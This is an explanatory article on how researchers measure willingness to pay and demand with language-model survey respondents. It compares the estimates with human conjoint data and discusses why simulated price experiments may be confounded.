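# Whether language models reproduce human willingness to pay and demand curves

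## How willingness to pay and demand are measured in people and in language models

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most money a buyer would give up for a good, or for a feature of a good such as fluoride in toothpaste. Firms estimate it before they set a price or decide which features to build, often by surveying people. In recent years researchers have put the same survey questions to large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. The model answers as a shopper would, and the researchers use its answers to estimate what a product or feature is worth and how sales would fall as the price rises. They then compare these estimates with human data.

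Researchers disagree about what comparisons between language models and people show. Some think models have learned realistic average valuations from text. Others argue that simulated price experiments are confounded, meaning that something else changes along with the price, so the effect of price alone can't be isolated. A third group finds the models' answers usable only after correcting them with human data. The disagreement concerns a few quantities that economists and market researchers first defined for people.

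### Demand as a count of people

CORE Econ's *Unit 8 Supply and demand*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains these quantities using a market for second-hand copies of a course book. The WTP of a student who needs the book depends on how important she thinks it is, how hard she works and how much money she has. No one will pay more than the price of a new copy in the campus shop, so WTP also depends on market prices. Each student who owns a copy has a willingness to accept (WTA), the lowest price at which she would sell it.

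A demand curve shows the quantity bought at each price with everything else held fixed. It can be built by ordering buyers from highest WTP to lowest and counting how many would pay at least each price. In the textbook's example, the first student would pay $20, the twentieth would pay $10, and WTP reaches zero at the fortieth, so 24 students would buy a copy at $8. With few buyers, the curve has visible steps. Macmillan's *Willingness to Pay and the Demand Curve* lists five people who would pay at most $59, $45, $35, $25 and $10 for a used book, so two copies sell at $40 and three sell at $30.

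If each person buys at most one unit, the demand curve shows how many people are willing to pay at least each price. Average willingness to pay doesn't determine the curve, because very different groups of people can have the same average.

Economists summarise how strongly demand responds to price with the own-price elasticity, which OpenStax's *5.1 Price Elasticity of Demand and Price Elasticity of Supply* defines as the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. On the course-book curve, each $1 increase in price reduces the number of buyers by two. At $10, 20 students buy, so a $1 increase raises the price by 10% and reduces sales by 10%, giving an elasticity of -1. At $15, only 10 students buy, so the same increase raises the price by about 6.7% and reduces sales by 20%, giving an elasticity of -3. An elasticity therefore applies at a particular price, and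 two studies that report different elasticities for the same product may have measured different points on the same curve.

### How researchers measure WTP in people

The most obvious way to measure willingness to pay is to ask. In a survey that CORE Econ's *12.4 Demand and buyers' willingness to pay* reproduces, 34% of respondents would pay less than $5 a month for Netflix, 18% would pay $5, 39% $10, 8% $15 and 2% $20 or more (rounded). Adding these shares from the highest price down gives a rough demand curve, with about 2% subscribing at $20, 10% at $15, 49% at $10 and 67% at $5.

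A closed question asks whether a person would pay a given price, yes or no. The answer reveals only whether that person's WTP is above or below the price, so the researcher shows different prices to different people. The share who say yes at each price traces the demand curve. Ideally the researcher assigns the prices at random, because otherwise the people who see high prices may differ from those who see low ones.

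In a conjoint study, people choose repeatedly between products that differ in features and price, usually with a no-purchase option, and the analyst infers WTP from their choices. According to *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026), Green and Rao introduced the method to marketing in a version that had people score whole product descriptions, and Louviere and Woodworth later proposed the choice-based form. Its advocates argue that it resembles shopping, whereas asking people directly what they would pay makes them unusually conscious of price and tempts them to answer strategically. However, *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025) estimates that a study of a single product takes hundreds of respondents, thousands of dollars and several weeks. Much of the interest in simulated respondents comes from this cost and delay.

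Answers to all of these questions are stated preferences: what people say they would choose when the choice has no consequences. Revealed preferences are inferred from what people buy. The economist Jerry Hausman, for instance, estimated demand for breakfast cereals from weekly cash-register data in large American cities. Sales data have the advantage of recording what people actually paid, but shops change prices for reasons that may themselves affect sales, such as a promotion or a holiday. A firm can avoid this problem by varying its prices deliberately and measuring how sales respond, though only once it has a product to sell.

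Laboratory methods can also put real money at stake when people state their WTP. In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery, a participant states her WTP and the experimenter then draws a price at random. She must buy at the drawn price if it is at or below her stated WTP, and she cannot buy if it is above. If she overstates her WTP, she may have to pay more than the good is worth to her, and if she understates it, she may miss a chance to buy the good for less than it is worth to her, so her best course is to tell the truth. Researchers can check hypothetical answers against the results of methods like this. *How Should Consumers’ Willingness to Pay Be Measured?* (Miller, Hofstetter and colleagues, 2011) compared four methods, including the lottery, with real purchases.

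People tend to overstate what they would pay when the question is hypothetical. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, pooled 77 studies that measured both hypothetical and real willingness to pay for the same product, and found an average overstatement of 21%. The overstatement was larger for more valuable products. It was also about 10 percentage points larger with indirect methods such as conjoint analysis than with direct questions, which contradicts the usual view among marketing academics. A language model that perfectly matches a human conjoint study would presumably reproduce the overstatement.

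### From choices to dollars

A conjoint study yields a list of choices, and it takes a statistical model to turn them into money. The standard one is the multinomial logit. Train (2012), in *Logit*, describes it as the easiest and most widely used model of its kind and traces the formula to work by Luce in 1959. The logit model gives each option a utility, a number that stands for how attractive the option is. Part of the utility, written V, is a weighted sum of the features and the price. The rest is a random term for everything the analyst does not observe. Under the logit's assumption about that random term, the probability that a person picks option j is

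P(j) = exp(V_j) / [exp(V_1) + exp(V_2) + … + exp(V_n)]

where the sum runs over all n options on offer, including the option to buy nothing. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the observed choices most probable. The weight on price is the price coefficient, and it should be negative.

For example, if an invented product has utility V = 2 - 0.5 × price and not buying has utility 0, then at $4 both options have utility 0 and half of shoppers buy. At $2 the utility of buying is 1, and the share who buy is exp(1) / [exp(1) + 1], or 73%. At $6 the utility is -1 and the share is 27%. The price elasticity in this model equals the price coefficient times the price times the share who do not buy, so at $4 it is -0.5 × 4 × 0.5 = -1.

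Adding a feature with a coefficient of 1.5 raises utility by 1.5, and each extra dollar of price lowers it by 0.5, so a $3 price increase cancels out the feature's effect. Half of shoppers therefore buy the product at $7 with the feature, the same share as at $4 without it. In general, WTP for a feature is its coefficient divided by the absolute value of the price coefficient. George Washington University's course slides, *Willingness to Pay & Market Simulation*, write this as the negative of the ratio because the price coefficient is negative.

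The rule has a consequence that matters a good deal for language models. Suppose every weight in the example doubles, so that V = 4 - 1 × price and the feature's coefficient is 3. The feature is still worth $3, because the doubling cancels in the ratio. Demand is quite different:

| Price | Share buying, original weights | Elasticity | Share buying, doubled weights | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
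| $2 | 73% | -0.3 | 88% | -0.2 |
| $4 | 50% | -1.0 | 50% | -2.0 |
| $6 | 27% | -2.2 | 12% | -5.3 |

A study can therefore correctly estimate willingness to pay for a feature and still badly misestimate how many customers would leave after a price rise.

Dividing by the price coefficient also makes the estimate fragile. If choices barely respond to price, the denominator is close to zero, and a small error in it produces an enormous WTP or one with the wrong sign. Carson and Czajkowski (2019) argue that the ratio approach has a substantive statistical problem, although other specialists in choice modelling think the two have partly misunderstood the issue. It is wise to check the price coefficient before believing any dollar figure derived from it.

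### Putting the questions to a language model

In *Using LLMs for Market Research*, Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025) apply the conjoint method to language models almost unchanged. Their prompt tells the model that it is a customer who was randomly selected for a survey while shopping. It describes two products with their features and prices, adds that the customer can always buy nothing, and asks which product, if any, the customer bought. The researchers send the same prompt dozens of times, sort the free-text replies into choices, pool them and fit a multinomial logit. In their pilot studies of March 2023, which used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, they collected 300 replies per pair of products. In their main studies of 2024, on toothpaste, laptops and tablets with GPT-3.5 Turbo, they cut this to 150 and then 50 because the answers barely changed with fewer replies. Each human respondent answered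 12 questions, but fatigue does not limit the model, so the researchers could ask it about every combination of features and prices.

OpenAI trained these models to predict text that people would write, and the training text probably includes product reviews and forum discussions. Brand and colleagues reason that a model that predicts well how people respond in many contexts must carry some information about their preferences. They acknowledge that reviews often leave out the price and the reviewer's income, and that people who post about their purchases are not a representative sample of buyers. They also tried asking the model directly for its WTP and judged the results inferior to those from conjoint, which spares human respondents that difficult question.

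The replies vary because of a setting called temperature. A language model gives a score to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), divides the scores by the temperature and converts them into probabilities with the same exponential formula as the logit above. At a temperature of 1, which Brand and colleagues used, the program draws the next token according to those probabilities. At 0 it always takes the most likely token, so repeating a question is nearly pointless. The steepness of a simulated demand curve depends partly on the temperature the researcher chooses. If the model replied with a single letter, halving the temperature would double every weight in the fitted logit, as in the table of doubled weights. Demand would look far more sensitive to price, but the WTP for features would not change.

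In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to 0, so the variation in answers came from the questions. They left out OpenAI's GPT-5 family because it does not accept that setting. They combined 480 hotel-room descriptions into 240 pairs and had each model choose one room from every pair on behalf of a user, answering only A or B. They wanted to know which trade-offs the models themselves make as travel assistants, and used human figures only as a scale for comparison.

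Prompts often need more than a shopping scenario. The sample prompt in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) explains what a choice experiment is and states that the task is a technical simulation rather than a real decision and that a valid answer always exists, evidently to prevent refusals. The model then adopts a persona, a description of a particular respondent, and answers the choice tasks one at a time, as that respondent would have done online. Personas can be much less detailed than this. Reusens and colleagues used two sentences about a business traveller whose company pays for everything, or about a student who travels as cheaply as possible.

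Fine-tuning trains the model further on a small set of examples, whereas a persona changes only the prompt. Brand and colleagues turned each human survey answer into a prompt paired with the choice the person made, so a study with 300 people and 12 questions supplied 3,600 examples. *Agentic Economic Modeling* proposes surveying perhaps a tenth of the usual number of people and using a fine-tuned model in place of the rest. It uses versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters.

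### Why many answers are not many people

Three hundred replies from one model are a different kind of data from a survey of 300 people, although analysts can use the same software for both. Reusens and colleagues treat all the answers from one model under one prompt as draws from a single distribution, whose variation is sampling noise rather than lasting differences in taste. They therefore fit a plain multinomial logit instead of a mixed logit, which lets the weights differ from person to person. Brand and colleagues quote a similar observation from Horton in 2023 that language models lack natural human variation in preferences unless the researcher introduces differences.

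A language model has learned from many people, so each reply might stand for a different one of them, which is roughly the hypothesis of Brand and colleagues. This may be good enough for estimating the total share of buyers at a given price, but not for analyses that have to follow individuals. Suppose half of simulated shoppers buy at $4. Half the population might value the product at $10 and the other half at $1, or everybody might be wavering at around $4. With people, the researcher can ask the same person again at $6 to see whether they would still buy. When each prompt starts afresh, nothing connects the "shopper" who said yes at $4 with any reply at $6. The researcher can still compare the total shares at the two prices, but cannot tell whether the same people would keep buying or which other features they care about.

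Collecting more replies from a model gives a more precise estimate of the model's own probability of answering yes, but that probability could still differ from the behaviour of real buyers by any amount. If half of a model's replies are yes, the standard error of that share is 5 percentage points with 100 replies and half a point with 10,000. Brand and colleagues calculate standard errors for their pilot studies as if the replies came from randomly sampled consumers, but they acknowledge that they cannot characterise the uncertainty precisely, and they give no standard errors for the willingness-to-pay figures.

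### What a match with people would require

The least demanding test is whether the price coefficient is negative, as it should be if people prefer to pay less. Not all models pass. When Reusens and colleagues tried smaller models, including Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, they found positive price coefficients, which imply a preference for higher prices, and a tendency to pick whichever option came first.

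The next criterion is size, meaning that the dollar value of each feature should be close to the human value. Most published comparisons concentrate on this. A model could match human dollar values closely and still get the slope of the demand curve wrong, as with the doubled weights, so its elasticities should be compared separately with human elasticities at the same prices.

The spread of WTP across people is even harder to get right, and it can matter more to a firm than the average. Suppose one group has 100 customers who would each pay $5, and another has 50 who would pay $9 and 50 who would pay $1. Average WTP is $5 in both groups. A seller who charges $5 takes $500 from the first group but only $250 from the second, which would bring in $450 at a price of $9. A simulation of the second group that got the average exactly right but put every customer close to it would lead the seller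 to set the wrong price.

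## The view that models have absorbed realistic average valuations

People write a lot about what they buy. They complain that a laptop costs too much, recommend a cheaper one, or explain why they switched back to an old brand. To predict such text well, a language model has to predict purchases, refusals and complaints about prices, and some economists conclude that it must contain something like a model of the buyers. If they are right, a trained model already contains the average valuations of a very large group of people, and researchers only need suitable prompts to elicit them.

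### From text to valuations

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) make the most general form of this argument in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. They call the simulated person *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory, and propose using it in the same way. The researcher gives it a budget, information and preferences, puts it in a situation and observes what it does. Their February 2026 version explains why this might work. The training text includes most published social science, so a model can learn from the literature that people dislike losses or buy less when prices rise. The text also includes a much larger amount of everyday writing in which people discuss what to buy, how to bargain and how to react to a price increase. Some of this writing is very old, such as the passage they quote from the Book of Amos, in which the prophet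 denounces traders who shrink the measure and inflate the price.

Having read about prices does not guarantee that a model's answers will come out in the right proportions, and a WTP estimate depends on proportions. Here Horton and colleagues appeal to the training procedure. The program gives a probability to each possible continuation of a text, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the words that actually followed. Suppose that 70% of shoppers in some situation write that they bought the product and 30% that they did not. If the model gives "bought" a probability of q, its average penalty is

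−[0.7 × ln(q) + 0.3 × ln(1 − q)]

The average penalty is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9. It is lowest, at 0.61, when q = 0.7, so the model does best by matching the true share. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. If training went well and the researcher samples replies at a temperature of 1, about 70% of them should be purchases.

However, the 70% is a share of what people wrote. Horton and colleagues accept that this record is incomplete and unrepresentative, since people choose what to post, journals choose what to publish and developers choose which text to train on. Developers also train the models further to follow instructions. Horton and colleagues count this as an advantage because it lets a model take on a role, but its goal is not to match frequencies in text, so the scoring-rule argument no longer strictly applies. *When Can You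 Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that models tuned with human feedback give opinions closer to those of richer and better-educated Americans. If the same were true of valuations, simulated WTP would tend to be too high.

Horton and colleagues' experiments mostly test the direction of an effect. In the one closest to a WTP study, 43 models acted as an employer hiring a dishwasher. One applicant had a year's experience and asked for between $12 and $17 an hour, and the other had none and asked for $13. A minimum wage of $15 raised every lower request to $15, so the experienced applicant often cost no more than the other. The models then hired the experienced applicant more often, in line with what Horton had found among real employers. The increase was about 8 percentage points when the prompt gave no typical wage for the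 job and more than 26 points when it did. Horton and colleagues recommend simulations mainly for exploring ideas before an experiment with people, and say the results still need empirical confirmation. All three researchers have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software runs such simulations.

Brand and colleagues also asked the harder question of whether the dollar amounts are right. They did not assume so, because a model might agree to pay $100 for a candy bar, and even if each answer were sensible, its answers to dozens of related questions might not form one consistent set of preferences. They focused on product features because laptop prices are easy to find online, but few people write down what an extra gigabyte of memory is worth to them.

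### Falling demand, income and habit

In *Using GPT for Market Research*, a set of slides from September 2023, Israeli, Brand and Ngwe first tested for the basic properties of demand. They told OpenAI's text-davinci-003 about a customer with an income of $70,000 who had seen a Surface Laptop 3, and asked whether the customer bought it. The share of purchases fell as they raised the price from $750 to $1,250. When they added a MacBook Air at $999, the price of the alternative also affected the choices. The model tended to pick whichever laptop came first, so they randomised the order in the later conjoint studies.

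When the customer's income in the prompt was raised from $50,000 to $120,000, the model accepted high prices more often. In a toothpaste version, the model was more likely to choose Colgate when the prompt said the customer had bought it last time. Economists call this pattern state dependence, and it is common in real supermarket data.

A fourth test gave weaker evidence of diminishing marginal utility, people's tendency to value an additional unit of a good less when they already have plenty of it. *Using GPT for Market Research*, the May 2023 working paper by Brand, Israeli and Ngwe, had listed this among the realistic results. By September, Israeli and colleagues described the evidence for it as minimal.

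Passing these tests rules out random answers, but it is weak evidence that a model has absorbed people's actual valuations. A model could learn from any economics textbook that people buy less at higher prices and that the rich are less sensitive to price, and it could apply both rules without any information about where the demand curve lies. The position of the curve depended on the wording of the prompt. Brand and colleagues found that the customer declined to buy in only a handful of replies when the prompt ended with "Which laptop, if any, did you purchase?" Many more declined when it asked whether the customer had bought a laptop and, if so, which one. The split between the two laptops among those who did buy stayed similar. A firm could perhaps have used these replies to compare its laptop with a rival's, but probably not to forecast how many it would sell.

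Brand and colleagues also asked the model directly for the most it would pay for whole products, a thousand times for each product. The median answer was $1,000 for the Surface, close to its market price, $15 for a glass of wine in a restaurant and $2.50 for a glass of soda there. It was lower for a can of soda in a supermarket than for the glass in a restaurant. These answers are sensible, but they could be remembered prices rather than valuations, as Brand and colleagues acknowledge.

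### The fluoride pilot

The first comparison of a model's dollar valuations with people's came in March 2023. Brand and colleagues offered text-davinci-003 a choice between Colgate and Crest, each with or without fluoride and priced at $0.99, $1.99 or $2.99. The 36 combinations produced 10,800 replies. According to Israeli and colleagues, collecting them took 35 minutes and cost $3.

The human figures came from a study by Fong, Guo and Rao, who surveyed 401 people about toothpaste and 155 about deodorant in September 2020. The study made a good benchmark because they had checked their estimates against real market shares. The model also could not have memorised the results, since according to Brand and colleagues its training data ended too early to include the study.

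For toothpaste, the logit fitted to the language model's replies gave a price coefficient of -0.484 and a fluoride coefficient of 1.647, which imply a willingness to pay of $3.40 for fluoride, 4% above the human figure of $3.27. For deodorant, the replies implied that shoppers would pay $0.91 to avoid aluminium, 54% below the human figure of $1.97. That error contradicts Brand and colleagues' statement that both estimates come within 50% of the human values. Their results table also contains another version of the deodorant model, which gives $0.99. This is still about half the human value, but the error of 49.7% is just inside the limit. The mismatch may be a slip in choosing the column, because the $3.40 comes from the simpler version of the toothpaste model and the $0.91 from the more elaborate version of the deodorant model.

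The choice of method also matters here. Besides the conjoint questions, Brand and colleagues asked the model directly how much more it would pay for the feature, and they worked out a value from the horizontal distance between two demand curves, one for the product with the feature and one without. For fluoride, conjoint was much the closest to people:

| Method (pilot) | Fluoride | Avoiding aluminium |
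|---|---|---|
| Asking directly, average reply | $1.20 | $1.30 |
| Distance between demand curves, at a price of $3 | $1.19 | $1.26 |
| Conjoint | $3.40 | $0.91 |
| People (conjoint) | $3.27 | $1.97 |

For aluminium, conjoint gave the estimate furthest from the human figure. There is still a good reason to prefer it, since the human figures also come from conjoint. But if the model had simply absorbed an average valuation of fluoride, it would be odd for its estimate to be $1.20 or $3.40 depending on how the question is asked. People's answers also vary across survey methods, so this is not conclusive.

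The pilot coefficients also imply a demand curve, but the match on fluoride is little evidence that this curve is realistic. When both brands contain fluoride and Crest costs $1.99, Colgate's predicted share is 29% at $1.99 and 20% at $2.99. The own-price elasticity at the lower price is about -0.7. Colgate would therefore lose less than a third of its buyers after a 50% price rise, even with an equally good rival a dollar cheaper, which seems like rather low price sensitivity.

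### The larger studies of 2024

Brand and colleagues then ran five surveys of their own in April 2024, with about 300 Americans in each, and put nearly identical questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The results below come from the October 2025 version of their paper.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's values came closest to human ones for laptop storage and memory. They were 64% to 90% of the human values and put the two features in the same order. A second survey with new respondents produced similar results. The model also valued cinnamon and strawberry toothpaste below mint, as people did, and by roughly similar amounts, though its discount for strawberry was larger.

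Fluoride, the success of the pilot, went badly:

| Set-up | Model | Simulated WTP | Human WTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, customer's income stated | text-davinci-003 | $3.40 | $3.27 |
| Pilot repeated | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $4.42 | $3.27 |
| Pilot repeated, income left out | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $4.95 | $3.27 |
| New survey, with flavours added | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $8.20 | $2.60 |
| New survey, with unusual flavours too | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $9.30 | $2.90 |

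The human value barely changed between surveys, while the simulated one nearly tripled. Brand and colleagues attribute the last increase to the added flavours and the inclusion of pairs from the same brand. They note that these changes altered the model's preferences but not people's. They also suggest that the model's default customer is wealthier than the one described in the pilot, because the simulated value rose when they left out the customer's income.

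No two toothpastes in the survey differed in price by more than $2, so the larger WTP estimates, such as $8.20 for fluoride, come from extending the fitted model far beyond any choice that GPT-3.5 Turbo faced. Its replies show only that it would still tend to choose fluoride at a $2 premium. The human estimates also exceed $2, but by much less.

Some of the valuations estimated from GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies had the wrong sign. People valued a MacBook more than a Surface with the same specification, but the model's replies in the second laptop survey implied that the MacBook was worth about $103 less. People also preferred larger screens, while the model's replies implied that each extra inch reduced a laptop's value by about $12. Brand and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured 13-inch screens over both smaller and larger ones, so a survey offering only 13 and 15 inches was bound to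 produce a negative value. They attributed the screen-size error to this design. But the human respondents saw the same two sizes and preferred the larger one, so the model's preference still differed from theirs.

Two of the surveys included product features that did not exist. Human respondents disliked both cucumber and pancake toothpaste, valuing pancake about $7 below mint, but GPT-3.5 Turbo gave both flavours a positive value. The survey's introduction announced the new flavours, and this seems to have raised the model's valuations. When neither product had a new flavour, the model bought toothpaste less often than in the first survey, and one simulated customer said they were buying nothing that day because they would like to try the new flavours. The same announcement had no such effect on human respondents.

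The invented laptop feature was a built-in projector. GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies implied a value of about $1,074 for it, around three times the human figure and more than the $1,000 price of the cheapest laptop on offer. Brand and colleagues collected almost 3.5 million replies for this survey, and when they re-estimated the value from a random 1% of them, they got $1,075. The estimate was extremely precise, but too far from the human figure to help anyone decide whether to build the laptop.

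Tablets were the worst category overall. The simulated preference for an iPad had the right sign and came within $50 of the human value, but the values for storage, memory and screen size were 70% to 312% too high.

Defenders of the view can fairly attribute the failure on pancake toothpaste to a lack of reviews for a model to learn from, but this does not explain the other misses. The MacBook must be among the most discussed laptops, and fluoride is a well-known ingredient, so both should have been among the easiest features to value if plentiful text were enough. Brand and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 Turbo performed well in some contexts and struggled in others, and did not treat this as a contradiction. At this stage, a market researcher would have found it hard to know in advance whether the model would perform well in her context.

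### The same survey with six models

If language models absorb average valuations from text, models trained on similar text should give similar values. Brand and colleagues repeated the first laptop survey with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3, and compared the results with those from GPT-3.5 Turbo and from people. They used 50 replies per question, except for the larger Llama model, which they ran on their own computers and could ask each question only twice.

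The two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, came much closer to people's valuations than the Claude models or the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama did. The smaller Llama greatly undervalued every feature. The Claude models undervalued features less, but they valued the MacBook far more than people or the other models did, and they were furthest from people on screen size. The two OpenAI models also differed from each other in how they valued the MacBook and the screen. In a separate test with sizes from 11 to 17 inches, GPT-4o preferred 15 inches rather than 13.

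The most favourable result for this view is GPT-4o's valuation of a built-in laptop projector at about $333, which was close to the human value and about a third of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Brand and colleagues obtained it without additional training. Since no laptop with a built-in projector existed, GPT-4o cannot have copied the number from a review. They also got close to the human value by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on human answers, but that supports a different claim about what models can do. Perhaps more capable models form better averages, in which case the errors of GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly reflect the limits of that model.

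However, a result for one feature is weak evidence for that conclusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a strong model for its day released at about the same time as GPT-4o, gave values further from people's than the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did. General ability does not seem to explain which models gave good estimates in this survey. Without human data, nobody could have known which of the six models gave realistic values for the MacBook.

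### How the authors' own summary changed

Brand, Israeli and Ngwe have described their findings quite differently over three years. Israeli and colleagues ended their 2023 slides by saying that "GPT can serve as a powerful tool for understanding customer preferences." Their evidence then was the demand tests and the pilot. In the updated slides from May 2024, *Using GPT for Market Research* (Israeli, Brand and Ngwe, 2024), they kept the sentence but added that they were still working out how useful and general the method was, and listed new products and differences between customers as questions for further work.

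Brand and colleagues reported all the misses above in the October 2025 version of their paper, but still wrote in the abstract that their WTP estimates were "realistic and comparable to estimates from human studies". In the body, they called the unaided model's answers a useful signal but not a replacement for human ones. They also warned that a firm could draw wrong conclusions about new features, such as that customers would welcome pancake toothpaste. The Marketing Science Institute's one-sentence description of the paper, from November 2025, mentions that GPT-3.5 Turbo replicated findings for existing features but leaves out the failures.

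In the revision of 30 April 2026, Brand and colleagues brought the abstract into line with the results. They now describe the estimates as only sometimes comparable to human ones and "often inaccurate and in some cases wrong-signed", and they have changed the paper's stated subject from the "uses and benefits" of language models to their "uses and limitations". They end by recommending that language models supplement human studies rather than replace them, with the most reliable gains coming from fine-tuning when a firm already has survey data from the same category and population.

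The wrong signs were already in the October 2025 version, so new evidence isn't needed to explain the new wording. But the change means that the researchers most closely associated with the optimistic view no longer hold it in its simple form. Anyone citing the paper for the claim that language models produce realistic valuations should specify the version.

### Tests by other researchers

*The Viability of Large Language Models for Conjoint and MaxDiff Analysis*, by the market research company Ipsos, describes one of the largest tests in the field, comparing over 250,000 model responses with real-world data. (In MaxDiff, respondents pick the best and worst items from a list.) Ipsos shares the results only on request, and its public description includes no figures for them, so the test can't be used as evidence for either side.

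The Harris Poll's *Can Generative AI Replace Market Research?* (Nelson, 2024) compared six unnamed language models with a pricing study that the company ran in 2023 for a premium brand of packaged goods sold in warehouse clubs such as Costco. The study surveyed 523 people using a shelf-based conjoint exercise and a simplified form of the Van Westendorp method, which asks at what prices a product would begin to seem like a bargain or too expensive. The models' optimal prices were higher than the survey's in 81% of cases, often by more than 25%. When Nelson asked for a good bargain price and a good high-end price, the models often gave the same number for both. Some applied an elasticity of -1 whatever the product, so that a 10% price rise would reduce sales by 10%.

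Nelson suspects the models learned from online prices, which are generally higher than those in warehouse clubs. When he added real online prices to the prompts, the answers became less consistent.

Nelson asked the models to estimate prices and elasticities directly, whereas Brand and colleagues had them answer as shoppers and inferred the values from their choices. A defender of absorbed valuations could reply that Nelson asked for the wrong thing, and the pilot gives this reply some support, since direct questions about fluoride did much worse there than conjoint. But direct answers were too low in the pilot and too high in Nelson's test, so no simple rule would correct them. The Harris Poll also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the surveys that the models would replace.

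Two papers from 2026 reached different results. The hotel-room choices that Reusens and colleagues collected from models implied WTP generally above their human reference, although the models were acting as travel assistants and not imitating a population of guests. Tigre and Souto list GPT-3.5's projector valuation among the known failures of synthetic consumers. They ran their own tests on Twin-2K-500, a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, built for simulating each person. On its pricing questions they found no failure in the full sample, though they did not consider the simulated answers trustworthy for particular subgroups. This is some support for the claim about averages, but the simulations started with a great deal of information about each individual, and the view at issue is that a model needs none.

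All the models in the studies by Brand and colleagues are now out of date. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) used GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash, which are much newer and can interpret images. Two of the three authors work for the company Intellicia. The researchers gave each simulated shopper a persona based on a real or described household, showed it pictures of supermarket shelves and recorded what it bought. When they changed the prices of half the products by 20%, the own-price elasticity was -1.09. They compare this with -0.70 for items at Walmart and an average of -2.62 across published studies.

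A result between those two figures is reassuring but not very informative, because they differ by a factor of almost four. The 2023 toothpaste pilot, whose shoppers responded weakly to price (an elasticity of about -0.7), would have narrowly passed the same test. Part of the response also comes from the researchers' software, which includes a fixed elasticity term and a rule that turns the model's stated interest in a product into a probability of buying it. When Kim and colleagues removed the elasticity term, most of the price response remained, whereas a simple rule-based shopper lost nearly all of its response. The models therefore seem to contribute some price sensitivity of their own.

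The newer models also still favour particular positions. In separate tests with lettered shelf images, Kim and colleagues found that the label A raised the odds of a product being chosen by up to 8.8 times, and they had to estimate and remove this effect to identify which products the models favoured. Their price test measures how purchases respond to price but does not put a dollar value on any feature, so we cannot tell from it whether a model of 2026 would still pay three times too much for fluoride.

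## The view that simulated price experiments are confounded

In the simulated price tests described so far, researchers change the price in the prompt, compare how often the language model buys, and treat the difference as the effect of price. With people, this is valid if the researcher assigns prices at random. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue that it is usually invalid with a language model because the rest of the simulated scene changes along with the price. If they are right, a simulated demand curve can be badly wrong even when the model's training text contained good information about what people will pay. Gui and Toubia, both at Columbia Business School, have revised the paper several times since 2023, changing the models and tests.

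### A shopper invented after the price is set

Suppose a shop tosses a coin to decide whether to charge each customer $4 or $6 for a 12-pack of Coca-Cola. The customer's income, the price she paid last month and the price of the Pepsi next to the Coca-Cola are all fixed before the toss. The toss can't change them, and on average they are the same in both groups. If fewer people buy at $6, the price must be the reason.

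When a language model generates a simulated customer's reply, it fills in whatever the prompt leaves out, such as the customer's income and memories, based on the whole prompt, including the price. In ordinary text and sales records, a $6 pack tends to be sold in more expensive shops, where Pepsi also costs more, or bought by richer customers. Setting the price to $6 may therefore also change which customer and shop the model simulates.

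Gui and Toubia express this with a simple equation:

Y = β × D + U

Y is the purchase decision, D is the price, β is the effect of price that the researcher wants, and U stands for everything else that affects the purchase. When a shop sets prices at random, U is unrelated to D, and comparing purchases across prices gives β. When U moves with D, the comparison gives

b = β + Cov(U, D) / Var(D)

where the last term is the average change in "everything else" for each extra dollar of price. To take invented numbers, suppose an extra dollar on Coca-Cola lowers the chance of a purchase by 10 percentage points if nothing else changes, and an extra dollar on Pepsi raises it by 8 points. If the model imagines Pepsi costing 80 cents more for every dollar added to Coca-Cola, the last term is +6.4 points. The researcher then measures a fall of only 3.6 points per dollar, and demand looks about a third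 as steep as it should.

The error carries over to willingness to pay for features, which analysts calculate by dividing a feature's coefficient by the price coefficient. In the same example, a feature that raises the chance of purchase by 20 points is worth $2 at the true price effect and about $5.60 at the measured one. The 2024 study by Brand and colleagues found a similar gap for fluoride, which GPT-3.5 Turbo valued at about three times the human figure. But the same model's values for laptop memory and storage were below the human ones, and an understated price effect would have raised those too, so confounding can't be the only source of error in those studies. Their prompts also stated the prices of both products, which should remove at least the problem of the imagined rival price.

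### Forty supermarket products

In the first version of the paper, from December 2023, Gui and Toubia told GPT-4 that it was a customer in a store and asked how likely it was, from 0 to 100, to buy a 12-pack of Coca-Cola at various prices. The answer did not change between $2 and $4, and the overall elasticity was about -0.15. They then took a popular product from each of 40 categories and varied its price by up to 60% in either direction. The average elasticity was -0.14. Studies of real supermarket sales find median elasticities between about -1.8 and -3.

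Those studies covered other products and shops, so Gui and Toubia later ran their own experiment to get a closer benchmark. They recruited about 1,000 Americans through the survey platform Prolific and paid extra for a representative sample. Each person said yes or no to buying each of 40 products, from an 88-cent can of cat food to a cooked ham at $29.99. The researchers drew the price for each person and product at random from 11 levels, from zero to twice the regular price on Walmart's website. Respondents saw only one price per product and did not know the others. The design should give roughly 40,000 answers, or about 3,600 at each price level.

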